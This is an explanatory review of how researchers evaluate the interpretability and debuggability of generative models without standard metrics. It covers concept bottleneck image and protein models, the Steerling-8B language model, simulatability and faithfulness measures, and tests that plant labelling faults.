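# Evaluating the interpretability and debuggability of generative models without standard metrics

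## What interpretability and debuggability mean, and why they have no standard metric

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce data such as text, images, computer code and protein sequences. Developers judge them first on the quality of their output, for which they have standard scores. Many developers also claim that a model is interpretable, meaning that people can understand what it does and why, or debuggable, meaning that people can find and correct its faults. Researchers have argued for about a decade over how to test these claims but have not settled on a measure for either property.

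In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. They described the result as a "controllable, interpretable, and debuggable LLM by design" (an LLM is a large language model). The models contain a concept bottleneck, a layer whose known units each represent one named property, such as electric charge or aromaticity. A single linear layer then makes a prediction from those units and other information that the named properties don't cover.

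To show that the model is interpretable, Ismail and colleagues plotted the weights of that last layer and compared them with textbook biochemistry. Acidic amino acids had negative weights for charge, basic ones had positive weights, and the three aromatic amino acids had high weights for aromaticity. To show that it is debuggable, they deliberately scaled the aromaticity values incorrectly in one small model. The weights for aromaticity came out close to zero, so they concluded that nobody could control aromaticity in that model, and their own attempt to do so failed.

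Anyone can open these models and read the weights, which is some evidence for the claim. But Ismail and colleagues report no trial in which protein engineers used the weights to predict what the model would do, or to repair a fault that nobody had told them about. Whether the claim needs such a trial depends on what "interpretable" and "debuggable" mean.

### The two properties

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) lists two narrower definitions: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. A person can have one of these abilities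 without the other. A commuter can predict a traffic light without knowing how its controller works, and an engineer who has every weight of a large network may still be unable to predict its next sentence.

A workable definition of interpretability is the degree to which a given group of people can understand, and so predict, what a model does and why. The group matters because a chart of weights that is clear to a biochemist may be useless to a hospital administrator.

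Software engineering already has a definition that can be applied to debuggability. The IEEE glossary of software terms, as quoted in Earth System Modeling's *Appendix A*, defines debugging as detecting, locating and correcting faults in a program. For the protein model, detecting means noticing that something is wrong with aromaticity. Locating means tracing the problem to the scaling of the aromaticity values rather than, for example, bad labels or a failed training run. Correcting means fixing the scaling, retraining, and checking that control has returned without damage elsewhere. The near-zero weights help with detection. It is less clear how much they help with location, since missing labels might well leave the same trace, and Ismail and colleagues already knew the cause because they had introduced it.

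Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no single meaning. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is any useful information people can extract from a finished model without necessarily learning how it works. Transparency can take three forms: a person can step through the whole computation in reasonable time, each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure has known mathematical properties, such as a guarantee that it converges on one solution.

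The protein model is interpretable in only one of Lipton's senses, and only in its last layer, whose units and weights have intuitive meanings. The layers below are an ordinary transformer (the standard network design for language models) with up to 3 billion parameters. Nobody can step through that many parameters by hand, and the transformer's training comes with no such guarantee.

Lipton also cautioned that the weights of a linear model can change sign when the modeller adds or removes other variables. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader who treats a single weight as the effect of a single concept can therefore be wrong even when every weight in the layer is visible.

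Lipton advised that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. This advice has not produced agreement on a definition. Nearly ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still described interpretability as ill-defined and used Lipton's three forms of transparency to classify its models.

### Faithfulness and simulatability

Much of the argument about evidence relies on two more specific terms, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the two with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge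 may be worse off than with no explanation.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to understand the model already, in which case they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that good results by users do not establish faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The example is contrived, but the same problem applies to any explanation that happens to look better when the model is right.

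Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. (Lipton used the word more strictly, to mean that a person can work through the whole model by hand.) It is easy to score because each prediction is either right or wrong. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a language model's explanation of one answer and guessed its answers to related questions. Their accuracy did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed, so asking people whether an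 explanation is clear or convincing is a poor replacement for a prediction test.

### Why generated output is harder to assess

Simulatability is easy to score for a classifier. If the model approves or rejects loans, for example, participants guess each decision and the experimenter counts the correct guesses. Scoring is harder for a generative model because its possible outputs are practically unlimited. Most generative models also draw each piece of output at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different results on different runs.

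Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted prediction to these conditions by treating a reader's expectation as a set of possible outputs, which a good explanation narrows. Suppose a model explains that its news summaries include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics. A reader cannot predict the summary's wording but can expect it to mention the ceremony. Limpijankit and colleagues split each explanation into small units of information, looked for new inputs to which all the units applied, and had annotators check which units appeared in the model's output. The explanation's precision is the share of units that appeared.

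For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, precision was 0.81 when the model explained itself before answering and 0.89 when it did so afterwards. For medical suggestions, precision was 0.51 and 0.59. The medical results are less reliable because annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of those explanations correctly, compared with 96% for the news. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, though the method doesn't depend on it. A larger problem is that precision doesn't account for what a reader would have expected without the explanation. Most news summaries mention the key event, so a reader with no explanation might have expected much the same thing.

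Generative models are also hard to debug. The IEEE glossary defines an error as a difference between a computed value and the correct one, but a summary or a newly designed protein has no single correct value. Random variation in the outputs also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a fault appears in 5% of outputs, a developer who makes a change that has no effect and then checks ten new outputs has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing no fault.

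Output quality, by contrast, has widely used metrics. The usual score for text and other sequences is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each missing or upcoming token (a word fragment, or here an amino acid). A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. On 10,000 antibody sequences, the 3-billion-parameter protein model of Ismail and colleagues scored 2.50, where 1 is perfect and 33, the size of the vocabulary, is equivalent to random guessing. ESM2, a conventional protein model of the same size, scored 3.01. For images, the usual score is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated pictures. A lower distance means a closer match. Two laboratories that follow the same procedure on the same model and data will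 get nearly the same number with either score, though both scores have critics.

Researchers have tried to give interpretability a score of this kind. In generative modelling, the main candidates were disentanglement measures, which rate how closely each internal variable of a model matches one of the factors that produced the data, such as the size or position of a shape. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that these measures require the true factors, which are known for artificial datasets but hardly ever for real ones. To their knowledge, nobody before them had compared the measures with what people understand.

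### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to actual use. In the closest kind, real users do real tasks with the model. For example, protein engineers use it to redesign an antibody, and the study measures how good their designs are or how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include explanations written by human experts as a baseline.

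The middle level still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that students or paid online workers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict an output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. These studies are cheaper and easier to control, but the simple task may not resemble the real one.

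At the lowest level, researchers evaluate models without human subjects. They pick a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of non-zero weights, and show that one model scores better than another. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted this kind of work for classes of model that experiments with people have already validated, a condition that later authors have often skipped. They also allowed it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The weight plots of Ismail and colleagues belong at this level, which raises the question of whether anyone has shown that people understand a generative model better through a linear last layer over named concepts.

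This classification supplies no metric. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not settle which stand-ins suit which applications. They suggested that researchers find out by filling in a large table of methods against real tasks, but conceded that every cell would be expensive. The practical obstacle has not changed since. Besides the model and test data that perplexity requires, an interpretability score requires a population, a task and a criterion of success, and each research group has chosen its own.

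### Two formulas, and what they require

The most explicit recent attempt at a common measure comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. They proposed five dimensions of evaluation. Four of them (faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity) call for measurements on the model. The fifth concerns people, and it includes two formulas:

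Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

P is a probability, measured in practice as a success rate, and the vertical bar means "given". Participants make predictions about inputs they have not seen before.

In a hypothetical test, fifty biochemists study a protein model's weight chart along with sample outputs, and fifty others see only the sample outputs. All of them then predict whether raising the aromaticity setting will make the model favour a particular amino acid. The first group is right 78% of the time and the second 70%, so the explanation utility is 0.08. Most of the 78% came from what biochemists already know, so that figure alone would have made the chart seem more useful than it was. If students who had never studied proteins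 took the same test and the rates were 66% and 50%, the utility would double to 0.16, even though the model and chart were the same.

For debugging, the two groups of biochemists each receive a faulty model:

| Stage reached | With the weight chart (of 50) | Without it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | 45 | 30 |
| Traced it to the right cause | 40 | 26 |
| Repaired it | 30 | 24 |

The debugging utility is 30/50 − 24/50, or 0.12. This figure doesn't show which stages the chart helped with. The chart made a large difference to noticing the fault, but among people who had found the cause, 75% repaired the fault with the chart and 92% without it. Perhaps the chart interfered with the repair, or perhaps it helped less skilled people reach that stage. Recording only the final repairs would not distinguish between these explanations.

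Both formulas require comparing people who have the explanation with people who do not. The second term in each is the success rate without the explanation, which cannot be found by inspecting the model's weights. Barez and colleagues acknowledged that such studies are expensive and that participants' expertise complicates the results, since an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to specialists in the domain where the model is used, and vice versa. They offered the framework as a starting point and wrote in the same review that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for evaluation.

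### Whether people have to come into it

Some researchers hold that only tests of human performance can support claims of interpretability. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) compared an explanation to a signal, because the sender cannot say that it explained anything until someone confirms that the receiver understood it. They searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they counted 128 (0.7%) that had tested a method with people. The count is surely too low, because they examined only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing, but they observed that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 also lacked a serious test, since their evaluations only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

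One reason Suh and colleagues found for leaving people out of evaluations was that a method is explainable by design and so needs no experiment. This argument against human testing has some merit. Even Lipton, who was strict about loose claims, held that if a model has some form of transparency, its developer can show this directly. For example, a developer can show that a layer is linear without testing it on users. Lipton did ask for evidence that post-hoc explanations achieve a stated purpose.

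Jacovi and Goldberg did not fully accept either view. They wrote that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone proves it, and that designers of such models must run the same faithfulness tests as everyone else. But they argued that those tests should not involve human judgement of the explanations, and that measuring user performance cannot replace them.

The evidence needed therefore depends on what exactly a developer has claimed. If the claim is that each known unit of a layer corresponds to a named concept, measurements on the network can support or refute it. Ismail and colleagues went further and wrote that their model lets domain experts assess what it has learned, and identify and correct unwanted behaviour, simply by visualising the weights. Testing that claim requires data on how experts perform, which the weight plots do not contain.

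## Arguing from how the model is built

A developer can use a model's design to argue that it is interpretable, without running a trial with users. If every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts, anyone who reads that layer should be able to tell what the prediction is based on. This kind of evidence requires code, arithmetic and some measurements on the network.

Concept bottlenecks are the most developed example of this approach for generative models. Researchers first built them into classifiers, then into image generators, protein models and, in 2026, a general language model. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo worked on all three generative versions. Each redesign addressed a weakness in the earlier argument.

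### A concept layer in an image generator

A classifier with a concept bottleneck first predicts concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then works out the species from those concepts alone. A generator can't do this, because no list of named properties covers everything in a picture of a face. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore added an unknown channel, which carries whatever the named concepts leave out. Their layer sits inside the generator and works in four steps:

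1. The early part of the generator turns its input, such as random noise, into a list of numbers, h.
2. For each concept, a network computes two vectors from h, one for the concept being present and one for it being absent. A further function uses both to estimate the probability that the concept is present.
3. The layer mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability. If "smiling" has a probability of 0.2, the mixture is 0.2 × the "present" vector + 0.8 × the "absent" vector.
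4. Another network computes one more vector from h for the unknown channel. The layer joins this to the concept mixtures, and the rest of the generator draws the picture from the result.

A user intervenes by overwriting the probability. Setting "smiling" to 1 sends only the "present" vector to the later layers, which then redraw the face.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

Total loss = task loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

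The task loss is the ordinary one for that type of generator. The concept loss penalises probabilities that disagree with the labels on the training images. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine similarity between each concept's vector and the unknown channel's vector, which is zero when the two are at right angles. Without this loss, the unknown channel might also store whether the face is smiling, and the later layers could use that information and ignore the user's setting. The constants α and β weight the two extra losses.

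Ismail and colleagues used the concept layer to interpret images as well as to edit them. They listed the three most probable concepts beside each generated picture and treated these as the most important to it. The design does not support that reading, because a deep network sits between the concept layer and the picture and can use a concept heavily, slightly or not at all. A generator could give "smiling" a probability of 0.99 and still use the unknown channel to draw the mouth.

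### Steerability accuracy

One way to test whether the later layers use a concept is to change it and look at the resulting image. Ismail and colleagues defined steerability accuracy to measure this. They trained a separate classifier to recognise each concept, with at least 98% accuracy on real images, and collected 1,000 generated images in which it did not detect the concept. They then turned the concept on and generated the images again. Steerability accuracy is the share of the new images in which the classifier detected the concept.

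They tested three families of generator on photographs of birds and of celebrities. The comparison methods were conventional generators that take the desired concepts as an extra input or as guidance. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network, best conventional method | 18.5 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
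| Adversarial network with concept bottleneck | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion model, best conventional method | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion model with concept bottleneck | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Variational autoencoder, conventional | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Variational autoencoder with concept bottleneck | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The bottleneck did best in every comparison, and its performance declined much less when the number of concepts rose from 8 to 40. But even the best result was only 25.6%, so about three in four attempts failed. Removing the orthogonality loss from that model lowered the figure to 19.9%, and removing the concept loss lowered it to 11.0%, so both extra losses helped.

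Later work has surpassed these figures. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) left a finished generator unchanged and trained only a small concept layer to insert into it. They reported 47.3% steerability for faces, against 25.6% for the earlier method. Their other method, a concept controller separate from the generator, reached 51.1%. It estimates concepts from the generator's internal state, then searches for a small change to that state that produces the desired estimate. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that the controller trades inherent interpretability for better steering, better images and faster training. Steerability is therefore weak evidence for interpretability, since their most steerable system was the one they did not call an interpretable model.

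Steerability accuracy also misses unintended changes, because the classifier checks only the concept the user turned on. If adding a smile makes the person look ten years younger, the attempt still counts as a success. Kulkarni and colleagues tried to prevent this during training by penalising the layer when flipping one concept changed the other named concepts. The success rate doesn't show how well this worked, and the penalty didn't cover changes outside the named concepts, such as a different background.

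In the protein study that opened the previous section, Ismail and colleagues did look for side effects. They changed each of 14 properties in turn and recalculated all 14 for the resulting proteins. Many of the side effects matched correlations in natural proteins, and some were unavoidable. For example, aromaticity is the share of three amino acids (phenylalanine, tryptophan and tyrosine) in the sequence, and the protein's absorption of ultraviolet light depends on two of these, including tryptophan, so adding tryptophan raises both properties. A useful measure of side effects would have to separate changes like this from faults in the model.

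The protein study also defined success more loosely, counting any movement of the property in the intended direction, so its near-perfect accuracy is not comparable with the 25.6% for faces. Ismail and colleagues put the success rate expected by chance at around 50%, but it is probably higher. They tried to raise each property in the 10,000 sequences where it was lowest, and almost any random edit to an extreme sequence will tend to move the property back towards the average. The competing models had the same advantage but did clearly worse.

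### Reading weights in the protein model

The protein model addresses the main weakness of the image generator by replacing the deep network after the concept layer with a single linear layer. A transformer reads a protein sequence in which some amino acids are hidden. A concept network uses the transformer's summary of the whole sequence to estimate 718 properties, and the model multiplies each estimate by a short learned vector. The unknown channel produces a vector for each hidden position. The linear layer combines both sets of vectors into a score for every amino acid, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

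Because the last layer is linear, each concept adds its estimated value times a fixed weight to an amino acid's score. Suppose a protein's charge has an estimated value of 0.8, and the weights are +1.5 for lysine, which is basic, and −1.5 for glutamate, which is acidic. Charge then adds 1.2 to lysine's score and subtracts 1.2 from glutamate's. This difference of 2.4 multiplies the odds of lysine over glutamate by about 11 (e to the power 2.4).

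Ismail and colleagues drew three kinds of conclusion from such weights. An expert can see which amino acids the model associates with a property such as hydrophobicity, and therefore which replacement would lower it. Comparing the weights of different concepts can expose a false association between them. If a concept's weights are near zero, nobody can control that concept, as in their test with wrongly scaled aromaticity.

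Some of the model's weights agree with biochemistry in impressive detail. The model had separate concepts for charge at pH 6 and at pH 7, and the weight of the amino acid histidine differed between them as chemists would expect, since histidine carries more positive charge in more acidic conditions. For hydrophobicity, Ismail and colleagues reported positive weights for six amino acids, in line with the standard Kyte-Doolittle scale. Leucine is missing from their list, although the scale rates it as more hydrophobic than four of those six. The weights alone don't show whether this is a fault in the model, a side effect of correlated concepts or an omission in the write-up, so an expert would have to decide.

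These properties were also the easiest to check. Software calculates aromaticity, charge and hydrophobicity directly from the amino acids in a sequence, so the model was largely recovering the formulas that had produced its training labels. Only 14 of the 718 concepts can be calculated this way. The other 704 are database annotations such as biological process, molecular function and species. Ismail and colleagues suggested that a user could read off which amino acids go with enzymatic activity, but there is no textbook formula for checking the answer.

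The architecture also limits what the weights can explain. A protein engineer can use them to learn which amino acids the model favours for proteins with a given property, but not why it chose a particular amino acid at a particular position. The concept estimates come from a summary of the whole protein, so they are identical at every hidden position. Concepts therefore add the same amount to tryptophan's score at position 40 as at position 41. If the model prefers tryptophan at one position and glycine at the next, the difference comes entirely from the unknown channel.

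### Steerling's five conditions

The most detailed design-based case so far concerns Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it as a masked diffusion model, which means that it generates text by filling in hidden tokens within a block instead of always writing from left to right. They inserted a concept module between the transformer and the last linear layer. For each token, the module splits the transformer's output vector into three parts:

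Output vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has its own learned vector, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, whose meanings are not set in advance. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting both. The unknown channel consists of the unnamed concepts and the residual.

Madsen and colleagues trained the module with three losses in addition to the usual language-modelling loss. A concept loss compares the named concepts' activations with labels on passages of text. A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply what the named ones miss, so little is left for the residual. An independence loss penalizes storing the same information in both groups.

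Madsen and colleagues then set five conditions for when a developer can justifiably call such a model inherently interpretable. The conditions apply to a particular kind of explanation and a particular kind of intervention, not to the model as a whole.

| Condition | What it requires | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Architecture |
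| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change a token's score | Architecture, for edits just before the last layer; measurement for all others |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | Training records, then measurement |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description accurately conveys to people what its variable encodes | Measurement |
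| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | Measurement |

Explanations of ordinary models tend not to meet the first two conditions. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a trained model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. Madsen and colleagues also pointed out that two models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory post-hoc explanations for the same input. In their approach, the list of concepts and the method of calculating contributions stay the same across training runs. The contributions could still differ between runs, so a fixed list of concepts removes only part of this problem.

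### What the arithmetic guarantees

Suppose Steerling gives the next token a logit of 4.0. (A logit is the raw score that softmax converts into a probability.) A named concept, "sports", contributes 2.0, an unnamed concept contributes 0.5, and the residual contributes 1.5. If someone removes only "sports" just before the last layer, the logit falls to exactly 2.0, as the explanation predicts. Nobody needs an experiment to confirm this, because the logit is the sum of the contributions.

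Removing the variable would still lower the logit by 2.0 if the concept were misnamed, for example if the variable responded to male pronouns and had nothing to do with sport. The guarantee therefore applies to the size of the drop and doesn't show that the label is correct.

A concept can add to a token's logit and still make the token less likely, because the token's probability also depends on the logits of other tokens. Suppose "sports" supplies 2.0 of this token's logit of 4.0, and 2.5 of its only rival's logit of 3.0. The token leads by 1.0 and has a probability of 73%. Removing "sports" leaves logits of 2.0 and 0.5, which widens the lead to 1.5 and raises the token's probability to 82%.

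Madsen and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to suppress a concept by subtracting its contributions from all the logits. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" this way promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose logits the concept had been lowering. They changed the method to subtract only from the logits that the concept raises.

A more basic problem is that the sum balances because the residual is defined as the remainder. Someone could split the logits of any ordinary language model with a linear last layer just as exactly, by subtracting any mixture of 33,732 random vectors from its final internal state and calling the remainder a residual. Since Steerling's three parts always add up to the original vector, the module has no effect on the finished model's output until somebody intervenes, and the intervention must hold the residual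 fixed. If the model recalculated the residual after "sports" was removed, the residual would grow by 2.0 and the logit would stay at 4.0.

This makes nativeness a weaker guarantee in Steerling than in the protein model, where the linear layer receives only the concepts and the unknown channel, and nothing restores a removed concept. Madsen and colleagues warned that if the residual contributed most of the prediction, the decomposition would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To counter this, they used the reconstruction loss and also deleted parts of the residual at random during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model had to learn to predict without them. The architecture doesn't show how well this worked, so that has to be judged by measuring coverage.

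Validity also had to be measured. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Over 72 random concepts, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which is a better combination. About a third of concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a failure they associated with rarer concepts. They concluded that training had never exposed the model to this kind of steering and that it had no means of responding to it.

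They then added short phases of steering training, in which they pushed concepts and rewarded the model for responding. By the end of this stage, the scores were 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The stage also included 150 billion tokens of new text, which accounted for some of the improvement. In a smaller comparison that isolated the steering phases, the combined score (the harmonic mean of the two ratings) was 1.09 without them and 1.19 with them. The design had satisfied nativeness from the start, but the model failed to respond to its own concepts until they tested it and trained it to do so.

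### Concept leakage

Misnaming is an extreme case. A more common worry is concept leakage, in which a variable encodes what its name says but also carries other information. Madsen and colleagues gave the example of a "sports" variable that also holds information about gender. All the contributions are still correct, and nativeness, agreement and validity still hold. But a user who turns up "sports" also changes the gender of the people in the text, and a user who sees no gender concept on the list of contributions wrongly concludes that gender played no part.

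Leakage arises because the model is trained to predict well, and any variable that reaches the last layer can carry information that helps it do so. The image generator left a lot of room for leakage because both vectors for each concept came from the same internal state h. Even after a user set "smiling" to 1, the "present" vector could carry details of age or lighting. Ismail and colleagues listed leakage among the image generator's limitations.

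Information can also leak in the other direction, when the unknown channel stores a named concept. Suppose the vector for "sports" is (1, 0) in texts about sport and (−1, 0) in all others, while the unknown channel holds (0, 1) in texts about sport and (0, −1) in the others. The two vectors are always at right angles, so the orthogonality loss is zero, yet whether a text is about sport can be determined from the unknown channel alone. Removing the "sports" vector would therefore leave all of that information available to the later layers. Ismail and colleagues conceded in the protein study that this loss encourages separation but doesn't guarantee it, and that some concept information can remain in the unknown channel.

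Steerling's independence loss is stricter. It measures whether the named and unnamed parts vary together over many tokens, and it would catch the copy in this example. It detects only linear relationships, which Madsen and colleagues defended on the ground that the last layer is linear too. The loss, where higher values mean more overlap, stayed low for most of the main training run and then rose sharply in the final third. It was 1.91 at the end of that run, 1.55 after the next stage, and 2.86 after training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained model, which is the version people would converse with, therefore separates its named and unnamed concepts less cleanly than its predecessors. Madsen and colleagues wrote that the cause was unclear.

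Developers' second defence is to stop the pressure for accurate prediction from shaping the concept variables. For the protein model, Ismail and colleagues trained the concept layer independently. For Steerling, Madsen and colleagues fed the correct labels to the last layer in place of the model's own estimates, always at the start of training and about half the time later. When they let this share fall to zero early in the training of a smaller model, its language ability did not suffer, but the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 otherwise. This is good evidence for the technique, but it also means that ordinary performance measures did not detect that the concepts were failing to match their names.

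A language model judge scored how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept most promotes. The final Steerling model averaged 3.81. This kind of automated interpretability score is better at catching wrong names than incomplete ones. For example, if a concept named "sports" promotes "league", "coach" and "stadium" along with one or two male first names, the judge's instructions call for a 4, meaning a good match with minor noise.

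The labels behind the names are also uncertain. Annotators labelled the celebrity photographs by attribute, and protein databases supplied most of the 718 biological concepts. No comparable list existed for general text, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. In their checks, a label counted as correct if the judge found the concept at least weakly present. They also tested a sample of the names on people.

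### How much goes through the unknown channel

Every team that tried to remove the unknown channel found that performance suffered too much. When Ismail and colleagues removed it from an image generator, the Fréchet inception distance rose to 44.1, compared with 8 to 10 for the complete models in their study. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a small version of Steerling, its accuracy at choosing sensible continuations of a text fell from about 36% to 31%. In their protein study, Ismail and colleagues called the unknown channel unavoidable and acknowledged that a model might come to rely on it and ignore the concepts.

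The reply in Steerling's case is to measure the reliance and publish it. The measure, which Madsen and colleagues call concept contribution, takes the absolute size of each part's contribution to a logit:

Concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the example above, this is (2.0 + 0.5) / 4.0, or 62.5%. For the real model, it averaged 85% after the main training run and 89% after instruction training. In smaller models, the figure rose with the computing power used for training. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models will rely more on concepts to make their predictions.

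The 89% includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. In the example, only 50% of the logit comes from a named concept, and a model could score 100% with no contribution from named concepts. Using absolute values can also mislead. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +4, the score is 71%, although the concepts cancel out and the final logit of 4 equals the residual. The share from named concepts would be more useful for understanding a prediction, preferably with positive and negative contributions listed separately.

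### Why a concept was active

A list of contributions shows how much each concept affected the output, but not why the concept was activated. If "sports" contributed 2.0 to a token in a letter about a legal dispute, the user would have to look for the reason in the transformer. The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the rest of the model is as opaque as any other language model. If a spurious cue activates the wrong concept, the list will still show that concept's effect on the output accurately.

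Madsen and colleagues reply that they describe inherent interpretability only as a guarantee about specified questions, and expressly deny that it makes the whole model understandable. They also offer a separate method for tracing an output back to the words of the prompt, which compares the model's response to each word with its response to a mask, a marker that means "no information here". Diffusion training routinely replaces words with this marker, so the model is trained to handle it. In an ordinary model, deleting or blanking a word can create an input unlike anything in training, and the response may mean little.

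This is an advantage, but the method is not exact in the way the concept contributions are. To save computation, it estimates each word's effect from gradients at points between the mask's vector and the word's vector. Training includes only the two endpoints, never a blend such as 40% word and 60% mask, although Madsen and colleagues describe the points in between as states the model was trained on.

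Such approximations can still work well. For the protein model, Ismail and colleagues used a gradient shortcut to choose which amino acids to replace, and compared it with masking each amino acid in turn. Edits guided by the shortcut changed the target property by 0.0435 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0459 for masking and 0.0218 for random choices. Any similar assurance about Steerling would also have to come from an experiment on the model.

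### From one token to a whole text

Exact agreement also applies to only one token at a time. For a longer passage, Steerling's explanation adds up each concept's contributions to all the tokens. If "sports" contributed 2.0 to each of ten tokens, its total is 20. This total correctly describes the text that the model generated, but it does not predict what the model would have generated without the concept. Removing "sports" may change the first token, and because each token depends on the ones before it, the two texts may have little in common after a few steps.

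The usual way of steering Steerling makes prediction harder still. The exact result applies to an edit just before the last layer, but Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector several layers earlier and again at every layer after that. These additions accumulate before they reach the concept module, and the layers they pass through are nonlinear, so a user can't calculate the effect from the list of contributions and has to generate the text to find out. In their conclusion, they say that a user can edit a concept and verify the "immediate logit-level effect", which is all the exact calculation covers.

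## Testing on models with deliberately planted faults

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and check whether the model's explanation reveals it. They know the right diagnosis in advance, as they would not with a natural fault, so they can mark each diagnosis as right or wrong.

In the simplest version of this test, researchers train a healthy model and a second model that differs only in the planted fault. They compute the same explanation for both and apply a rule fixed beforehand, such as "report every concept that the model predicts with less than 60% accuracy". Then they count the faults the rule detects and the false alarms it raises on the healthy model. A computer can do all of this, so the test needs no participants. If someone has to interpret a chart, the result also depends on who interprets it.

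### Spoiled concepts in image and protein models

Ismail and colleagues tested their image generators this way, using an adversarial network that generates coloured digits and a diffusion model that generates celebrity faces. They trained one version of each on correct concept labels and another on randomised labels, then tracked how accurately each version predicted the concepts in validation images not used in training. With randomised labels, accuracy never rose above chance.

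In a more targeted version of the test, they corrupted only the labels for "red" in the digit model and left "green" intact. The training loss for "green" fell as usual, but the loss for "red" stayed high. A histogram of concept probabilities also showed that the damaged model had failed to learn the distribution of "red". These signals identified the corrupted concept, which is more useful than a general warning that something is wrong.

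However, completely random labels are the easiest labelling fault to detect, because no classifier can learn to predict them on new images. One of the conventional generators in the same study also learns to recognise labelled concepts, so its accuracy would presumably have stalled too. Real labels are more often partly wrong. If 10% of the labels for a yes-or-no concept are wrong, a model that has learned the concept perfectly will score 90% on validation labels with the same error rate. A model trained on correct labels might also score 90% on a difficult concept, so the accuracy curve alone could not distinguish the two cases.

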